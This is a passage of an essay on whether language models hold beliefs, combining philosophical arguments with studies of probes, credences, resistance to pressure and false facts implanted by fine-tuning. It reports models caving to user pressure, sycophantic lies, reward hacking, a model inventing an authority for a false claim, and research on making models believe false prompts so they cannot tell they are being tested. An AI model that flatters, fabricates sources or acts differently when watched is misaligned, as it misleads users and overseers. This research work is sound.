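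Shanahan argues against attributing beliefs to simple systems mostly because they can't check their words against the world. He imagines Alice asking Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says it's Burundi, and so does BOT, a simple question-answering program. Alice might say that both of them knew, but Bob can look at a map, ask somebody or argue about it, whereas the model inside BOT only works out which words are likely to come next. It completes "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little" in the same way, and Shanahan points out that "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a proposition anyone could know.

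He concluded that nothing counts as a belief about our shared world unless the system can update its beliefs on evidence from that world. People don't have to check each belief, so Bob can have beliefs about Africa even if he has never been there.

Some readers thought Shanahan was saying that language models are mere word predictors and could never have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replied that he had only meant to discuss when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks it becomes more appropriate as systems can do more:

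1. A bare model is passive until someone builds it into a larger system. One can speak of the knowledge it encodes, but talk of its beliefs is misleading.
2. A simple chatbot does something, so it is natural to speak loosely of what it believes. But it can't go over to *that pot* and see whether it is full of water.
3. Some systems can take in images as well as text.
4. Others can also fetch web pages or run programs.
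5. A robot, or a character in a simulated world, can perceive its surroundings and act on them.

Sydney's assistant can't learn from its weights alone that the museum has changed its hours, but it can find out by searching the web and then change her plan. Many assistants now search the web and operate other software, so they do much more than BOT. But the search doesn't change the weights, so the whole system, rather than the model, responds to the evidence. Shanahan doesn't say when caution becomes unnecessary, and in 2022 he was still cautious about a robot that fetched sponges to clean up spills.

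The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who have thoughts and hopes about the weather but can't behave in any way. If such creatures are possible, belief doesn't require behaviour. But they do perceive the weather, so they don't support the view that a bare model has beliefs.

### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Representationalists would want to look inside the assistant. Researchers do this with *probes*, small separate programs that read a model's activations and try to tell whether the sentence it is processing is true or false. A successful probe may have found something other than belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation:

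| Criterion | What it requires | The museum |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model ought to have true beliefs. | It marks well-known opening hours as true. |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't depend on the wording. | If it marks "closed on Mondays" as true, it marks "not closed on Mondays" as false. |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way on different subjects. | The same pattern marks truths about museums and truths about numbers. |
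| Use | The model relies on it, as a believer would, to produce its output. | If researchers flip it to "false", the assistant suggests going on Monday. |

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and a representation can do well on one and badly on another. Some early probes were accurate on simple statements, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that they did little better than chance on statements containing "not". Whatever those probes had found was accurate on the original statements but not coherent. Conversely, a representation of what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories could be quite coherent but inaccurate about the real world, where Holmes never lived in Baker Street.

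Using information to guide behavior is closest to what functionalists mean by believing it, and is also the hardest to check. A model that is trying to deceive someone needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does, but gives very different answers based on them. Researchers therefore need to know a good deal about the model's goals and other internal states before they can say what a belief should make it do.

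Uniformity seems less essential. If Sydney's brain stored facts about places and facts about numbers in different ways, she would still believe both. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this criterion mostly as practical, because a uniform representation lets researchers read off beliefs on new subjects. They allow that a model might track the truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in *some* sense. The accuracy criterion is also partly practical. A system that had learned only falsehoods might have reasonable false beliefs, but it is easier to test whether a belief is true than whether it is reasonable.

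### Are output probabilities credences?

A language model's probabilities differ from credences, or degrees of belief, because the model assigns them to words, whereas a credence concerns a proposition. The model's probabilities are also about which word will come next in a text. If quizzes in the training text tend to have "yes" as the answer, "yes" may be likely for reasons unrelated to what the question is about.

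Hofweber and colleagues suggest a way of getting from one to the other. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the answers that amount to yes, such as "sure" and "indeed". Call this sum as(*p*), for assent. Do the same for answers that amount to no, and call it ds(*p*), for dissent. Then:

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Suppose the assistant's model gives a probability of 0.60 to yes answers about Monday closing and 0.15 to no answers. The remaining 0.25 goes to answers such as "I can't help with that", which the formula ignores. The credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8.

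Now suppose the same method gives a credence of 0.35 that the museum is *not* closed on Mondays. The two add up to 1.15, although they should add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues would call this a failure of rationality if the model aims at truth. They use the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better:

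| Credences in "closed" and "not closed" | Score if closed | Score if open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.35 | 0.163 | 1.063 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.151 | 1.051 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is closer to the truth whether or not the museum is closed. This gives a system a reason to prefer it if the system aims at truth, but not if it aims only to match contradictory web pages.

The formula measures only what Hofweber and colleagues call *revealed* belief, and they say this measure won't work for a model that has learned to lie. Role-play creates a similar problem. An assistant playing the receptionist may give "yes" a probability of 0.99 because that is the receptionist's line.

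On the threshold view, a system with no credences couldn't have beliefs, but it could if belief and credence are separate states. Neither view requires a system to feel sure of what it believes.

### Storing a sentence and endorsing it

The same weights let the assistant say when the museum is closed, recite a creed, give Sherlock Holmes's address and explain phlogiston. So storing information in the weights can't be enough for belief, just as storing it in semantic memory isn't enough for a person. To count as a belief, the information about the museum would also need something like a "true" tag that affects what the assistant does, which is roughly what Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for.

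A sentence in the prompt isn't automatically one of the system's beliefs either. If Sydney is planning a trip and types that the museum is closed on Mondays, the assistant will probably schedule her visit for another day. If she instead pastes in a chapter of her novel for proofreading, and a character says the museum is closed on Mondays, the assistant should correct the spelling without changing her travel plans.

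The retrieved note resembles an example that Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave in 1998. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, wants to visit a museum and looks up its address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. But Otto always carries his notebook and trusts it without question, whereas the assistant may not find Sydney's note, and if it does, it may rely on the museum's website instead. It is therefore hard to say that the assistant believes what is in the note before the search, though it might afterwards.

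The role is the least promising place to look for a belief, because the assistant treats the sentence as true only while playing the role, much as a lawyer accepts her client's innocence in court. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that instructions to play a character change a model's answers much more than its inner representation of truth, although some deeper kinds of training change both. A dispositionalist can end the role-play and see whether the assistant still avoids Mondays. This test assumes that the assistant has some way of behaving when it isn't playing a role. Some researchers think that "helpful assistant" is itself a character the model has learned to play. If they are right, the model is still playing a role after the role-play ends.

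None of this shows that a believer needs lasting memory. The assistant's weights don't normally change between conversations, so they don't store what Sydney types. But Jones believed for only a few minutes that his horse had lost, and the assistant could likewise believe something for the length of a conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that belief requires stability over time but leave the question open.

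### Why "the model knows" may not imply that it believes

Hofweber and colleagues reject a quick argument that seems to show that language models have beliefs. According to the argument, models know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it, so they believe it. Hofweber and colleagues reply that people can learn things from an object that knows nothing, such as what a word means from a dictionary or which animals have passed from tracks in the snow. Shanahan says much the same about encyclopedias.

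*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes this idea further, arguing that a model's words have no meaning because the model lacks the right kinds of intention, but that people can still gain knowledge from them. Even if this goes too far, the fact that Sydney learned the opening hours from the assistant doesn't show that the assistant knew them.

The quick argument probably uses "know" in two senses. The model does know things in the engineers' sense, which doesn't require belief. Knowing in the philosophers' sense does require belief on most accounts, so we would have to show that the model believes something before we could say that it knows it.

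If knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency, as Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel think, a model could have knowledge in the ordinary sense without belief. An assistant that gives the right opening hours whenever Sydney asks, but keeps booking her visits for Mondays, when the place is closed, would be like Juliet, the professor who underrated the athletes in her class.

### Whose beliefs would they be?

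The assistant's belief about the museum, if it has one, isn't about the assistant, and there is no obvious reason why the assistant would also need beliefs about itself. It does need to know what day it is to give good advice, since it could have the opening hours right and still send Sydney when the museum is closed. But it needs this to act at the right time, as Perry's professor does to get to his meeting, rather than to believe something about the museum.

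Davidson would disagree, since he thought a believer needs the concept of belief. Language models can produce sensible sentences about beliefs, but whether this amounts to having the concept is as disputed as whether they have beliefs. On Lewis's view, believing is ascribing a property to oneself. To believe that the museum is closed on Mondays, the assistant would have to ascribe to itself the property of living in a world where that is true, and it isn't clear what "itself" refers to.

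*This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six candidates for the self of an AI system, including the weights, a single running instance, the character, and the whole system with its tools. Chalmers argues that we instead talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping basket, which is no less real if several computers around the world maintain it.

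Even if belief doesn't require a self, we need to know what the believer is. Suppose Sydney tells a model that the museum is closed on Mondays, while another customer tells the same model in a separate conversation that it is open. If the believer is the set of weights, neither customer has changed its beliefs. If each conversation has its own believer, there may be two believers that disagree. If a single believer takes part in both conversations, it contradicts itself. A researcher who tests a model for coherence has to choose between these interpretations before counting contradictions.

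### Does a believer have to care?

Sydney can believe that the museum is closed on Mondays without having any opinion of the museum, and the same seems true of the assistant. Researchers who consider emotional valuation central to believing might say that a system without emotions has no beliefs. But people can believe, without any noticeable emotion, that there are fewer than four thousand planets, so it is hard to see why a machine would need emotion to believe something.

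A better reason to think evaluation matters is that beliefs guide action only in combination with desires. Chalmers thinks that part of having beliefs and desires is, plausibly, tending to do what you believe will bring about what you desire. On that view, a system without desires might not have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say it isn't clear that language models have preferences, but they think a model's true beliefs could explain its skill even if it has no desires.

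The goals that belief requires may be very simple. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, which doesn't imply that it enjoys the warmth. An assistant that rearranges Sydney's weekend so that she can see the clocks has a goal in at least this sense, whether or not it has feelings about the outcome.

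## What experiments on language models show

If Sydney's assistant believes that the clock museum is closed on Mondays, its plans should fit its answers, it shouldn't change its mind just because a user is unhappy with the answer, and something inside the model should mark the claim as true. Researchers have tested language models for each of these signs, mostly since 2025. A system without beliefs might also pass some of the tests, so it is important to consider other explanations for each result.

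### One number behind many answers

If a doctor thinks a patient has a 15% chance of kidney disease, we can predict a good deal about her from that one number. She will call the disease unlikely, she may still order a cheap test, and she will turn down an even bet that the patient has it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder ask whether a language model's answers fit together in the same way. They test whether belief guides behaviour, and their method has four steps:

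1. They collected 500 cases in each of three areas. Some were patients who might have kidney disease. Others came from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The rest were social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.
2. They gave each model 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, such as that the patient had the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
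3. They assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. From some of the cases, they estimated how each answer depended on *z*.
4. For new cases, they worked out *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

For yes-or-no decisions, the assumed relationship was:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and β > 0

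Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose α is 2.77 and β is 2 for the screening decision. The model is then equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is 0.2. It recommends screening about 75% of the time when *z* is 0.3 and about 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1.

Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking if the probability of disease, *p*, is above 0.2, because 4*p* is then more than 1 − *p*. The model should switch at the same probability if the prompt tells it to screen anyone with at least a 20% chance of disease, or says that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test.

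Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Llama 3.1 70B (released in 2024) to GLM-5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (released in 2026). For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which also tended to act only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet. Adding a second hidden number hardly improved the predictions, so one degree of belief seems to be enough for problems of this kind.

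A sceptic can point out that all 16 prompts about a patient contain the same patient profile. A hospital formula that calculated a risk score from age and blood pressure could also give 16 consistent answers, and few people would say it believes anything.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, both from 2025, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The models' decisions also fitted their probabilities better when both followed the same reasoning. So the hidden number can't just be a summary of the profile. It also seems to belong partly to a particular conversation, since two conversations with the same weights can produce different numbers.

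But the reasoning is part of the prompt by the time the model answers, and it may already suggest a number. A more demanding test would introduce unexpected evidence that a fixed formula could not take into account, such as news that the laboratory had mixed up two patients' samples. If all 16 answers then shifted together by a sensible amount, it would be harder to liken the model to a formula.

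### Holding on under pressure

People rarely stop believing that the Earth is round because a friend asks them to. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models hold such beliefs as firmly. They use *core beliefs* to mean beliefs that many other beliefs depend on, such as that 2 + 2 = 4.

Each conversation began with one of five false statements: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, or that 2 + 2 = 5. After the model rejected the statement, the researchers put pressure on it without offering evidence about the statement. They argued that the model was only repeating its training data, appealed to friendship and trust, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. The researchers counted a model as giving in if it asserted the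 false statement or explicitly suspended judgement about the true one.

The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. They found a way to make every model give in. The older models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were often enough. Some of the newer models resisted such appeals but gave in when the user argued that they could not independently check what they had learned, or when the user criticized their debating habits.

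These results don't show how often models give in, because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in if it did so even once. They also counted suspending judgement, although a model that stops saying the Moon landing happened after an argument about scepticism has done something much milder than calling it fake. A philosophy student may likewise admit in a seminar that she can't prove she has hands and still believe that she has them.

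The study tests resistance to change, but a belief can be easy to change. Jones, for example, gave up his belief about the horse within minutes. So even a model that always gave in could have beliefs, and Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the five propositions didn't behave as core beliefs. They didn't test people, so the study doesn't show how many humans would hold out for 20 turns.

The models may also have been going along with the user. One of the last prompts asks the model to state plainly, as shared ground, that the true claim is false. A model with a strong tendency to please could do this without changing its belief. The researchers told the models not to merely entertain the claim and excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but they accept that the models could still have been pretending without saying so. After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described the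 Sun circling overhead like a lamp. It could equally well have changed its belief or been making up a story.

A model that gives in to a user's claim that the Earth is flat may not believe it. One test would be to ask the model to plan a trip from Chile to New Zealand later in the same conversation. That journey is very long on the usual flat-Earth map, so if the model still gave a normal flight time, it was probably only being agreeable. The researchers suggest checking whether the model's inner representation of the claim changes when it gives in.

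### Beliefs put in by training

Researchers can also give a model a new false belief and see what it does with it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, did this mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024. They used 24 false facts of four kinds:

| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. |
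| An event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. |
| Subtle error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Glaring error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |

The study compared three methods. The first put a persuasive description of the fact in the prompt. The second altered the weights that link a subject to a fact about it. The third, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, trained the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook pages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

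The researchers tested for three marks of belief. They checked whether a model used the fact by setting tasks that depended on it indirectly. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write a program for a smart oven or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The researchers checked whether the belief survived challenge by telling the model that its training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the fact for four turns. They also used probes to examine how the model represented the fact.

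Models that had only read the fact in a prompt used it in their work but often dropped it when challenged. Altering particular weights worked badly throughout. Fine-tuning on documents worked best, producing models that used the new facts and mostly defended them unless they were glaringly false. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from 2025.

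The ordinary probes classified most of the false facts implanted by fine-tuning as true and the real facts they replaced as false. But they did the same for false facts given only in the prompt, which the models gave up easily, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from 2024. They trained probes to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated earlier. The model might still believe the falsehoods that were detected, because the invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes could have detected that difference instead.

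The fine-tuned model may have learned a story very thoroughly and be answering in keeping with it. The strict probe gives this reading some support, because it relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. Comparing how the model responds to good evidence and to mere insistence would help test the reading. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 450°F should reconsider when a tray of cakes comes out burnt, but not when a stranger asks "Are you sure?" for the third time. A storyteller would have no such reason to treat the two differently. Tests that count every refusal to change an answer as a sign of deep belief can miss this difference, because a believer should reconsider after seeing the burnt cakes.

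*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts these tests to a belief about *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes start behaving badly in other ways too. In the study, implanting a belief about reward hacking beforehand didn't prevent the bad behaviour from spreading. People's beliefs usually affect what they learn from later experience, so this is some evidence that the implanted belief lacked part of the role beliefs usually play.

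### Facts that are only in the prompt

The earlier results suggest that a model can use a statement in its prompt without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make models believe such statements. They did this because a model may behave better when it knows that someone is testing it, and researchers who could make it believe otherwise might see how it normally behaves.

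Sutradhar and Roger worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. Before any special training, the model often went along with a false claim in a marked part of the prompt, but it usually mentioned where the claim came from. In one test it went along with the claim 30% of the time, but only 8% of the time without mentioning the prompt. The researchers counted such an answer as belief only if it didn't mention the prompt, and they also checked the model's written reasoning. This is a sensible way to separate belief from acceptance, because someone who says "according to the brochure, the museum is closed" may have no view of her own.

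They then trained the model on invented documents about many different false facts, with each fact in the marked place, and tested it on new ones. On simple questions, the share of answers that counted as believing the new facts rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. One of the false facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, so a model that believed it should allow for the altitude when writing a travel guide. The new beliefs were easier to overturn by challenging the model than those of models trained on a single fact.

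In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the score again, but they note that it may only have taught the model not to mention the prompt. They therefore also used a *Jacobian lens*, a method that translates a model's activations partway through its processing into words, and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. These words were common when the original model processed a false fact. In the trained models, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones.

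That is better evidence than the answers alone, but the trained models also produced fewer such words for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, so training may have made them less likely to object in general. A useful next experiment would be to strengthen the signal for "false" inside the model and see whether the model stops relying on the fact. If nothing changed, the signal probably wasn't what guided its answers.

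In the same study, models trained on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones such as Hogwarts, so some of what looks like a new belief may be general credulity. But the lens showed that they still treated other false facts as false, which credulity alone doesn't explain.

### Looking for truth inside a model

Language models process text in a series of layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the trouble early probes had with "not" depends on which layer is probed. Probes trained on simple positive statements were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on, but from the fourth to the tenth they labelled almost all true negated statements false and almost all false ones true. In the middle layers they worked on both kinds of statement. The early layers may register that "Bern" and "Switzerland"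 belong together without yet taking account of the "not".

A probe might also succeed by picking up on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this by comparing earlier probes of Llama models from 2023 with a program that used only the words of each statement. When both were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on translations of Spanish words, the program scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, while the probes of the two larger models scored 0.97, a result that wording can't explain. The probes did much worse when they were trained only on statements that one number is *larger* than another and tested on statements that one is *smaller*, scoring 0.07 for a model with 13 billion weights and 0.55 for one with 70 billion. A score of 0.07 means the probe was wrong nearly every time, as one would expect if it had learned to detect whether the first number was bigger instead of whether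 the statement was true.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes of Llama 3.3 70B trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but failed to detect *sycophantic* lies, in which the model told users what they wanted to hear. A probe trained on all the types of example together did detect these lies. The model therefore seems to keep some record of the truth while flattering people, which is evidence against the possibility that it briefly adopts the user's opinion and so isn't lying. The narrower probes worked better on sycophancy in models that hadn't yet been trained to be assistants, which suggests that this training changes how models represent such cases.

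A probe that seems to detect truth may also instead detect what the model is supposed to say. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses probes fitted to answers in which the model followed its instructions. If a model is told to answer falsely every time and obeys, its answer is always the opposite of the truth. A probe could then appear to detect truth perfectly by reading off the answer and reversing it, but it would fail as soon as the model disobeyed.

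A probe may be detecting what is true, what people usually say, or what the prompt calls for. Researchers could distinguish the first two by testing the probe on common misconceptions, where the popular answer is wrong. To show that the state it detects is a belief, they would also have to change that state and see whether the model's plans change. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed this "use" criterion, and a probe's accuracy can't show that the state meets it.

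### Recognising what somebody else believes

Some well-known experiments test whether models understand people's beliefs, which is different from having beliefs. The three-year-olds with the sweet packet probably had a belief that many of them couldn't recognise afterwards. Conversely, a program could answer questions about people's beliefs by following a grammatical rule.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, studied whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks "Do I believe that?" The right answer is yes even if the claim is false, because people can believe false things. The published version covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards,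 starting with GPT-4o, were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The models often corrected the claim instead of answering.

When the believer was a third person, such as Mary, the newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy on false beliefs, compared with 15.5% for older ones. The newer models can evidently recognise that somebody holds a false belief, so their trouble with users' false beliefs is unlikely to come from lacking a concept of belief.

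Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, the last of which came out in 2026. They varied the verb and added instructions about checking facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the user's claim was false:

| User's wording | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
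|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

A single instruction removed much of the problem. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can usually do the task but confuse it with checking whether the claim is true. They also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it answered. This raised its accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71% and barely reduced its ability to check facts. Most of the other models improved little or not at all.

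The result for "vaguely remember" may have another cause. If remembering is factive, "no" is a defensible answer to "Do I vaguely remember that?" when the claim is false. This would explain why the score stayed lowest for that verb even when models weren't allowed to check facts, but not the trouble with "am certain", since people can be certain of false things. Asking about Piaget's kidnapping with "seem to remember" instead of "remember" would easily test how much factivity matters.

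### Reporting one's own beliefs

A model can also state how certain it is. Smolin and Wilder tested how accurate these statements are by asking each model once for a probability and using that answer to predict its other answers. For the best models, the stated probability was over 90% as useful as the hidden number they had inferred from all the model's other responses. For weaker models it was a much poorer guide. So when a strong model from 2026 gives a patient a 30% chance of having kidney disease, that figure is a good guide to what else it would recommend.

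The model can do this by looking at the patient's profile again and estimating the risk, without observing itself, just as Sydney thinks about armies and treaties when someone asks whether she believes there will be a war. This doesn't make the report any less accurate, but it means the experiment isn't evidence of introspection. To test for introspection, researchers could alter the model's activations without changing the text, then see whether its stated certainty changes along with its decisions.

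Models seem less reliable at reporting where their beliefs come from. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, the model took a false claim from the prompt, presented it as established knowledge, invented an authority to support it, and dismissed the true fact as outdated. People also make up reasons for their beliefs, but here the researchers knew the real source because they had put the false claim in the prompt.
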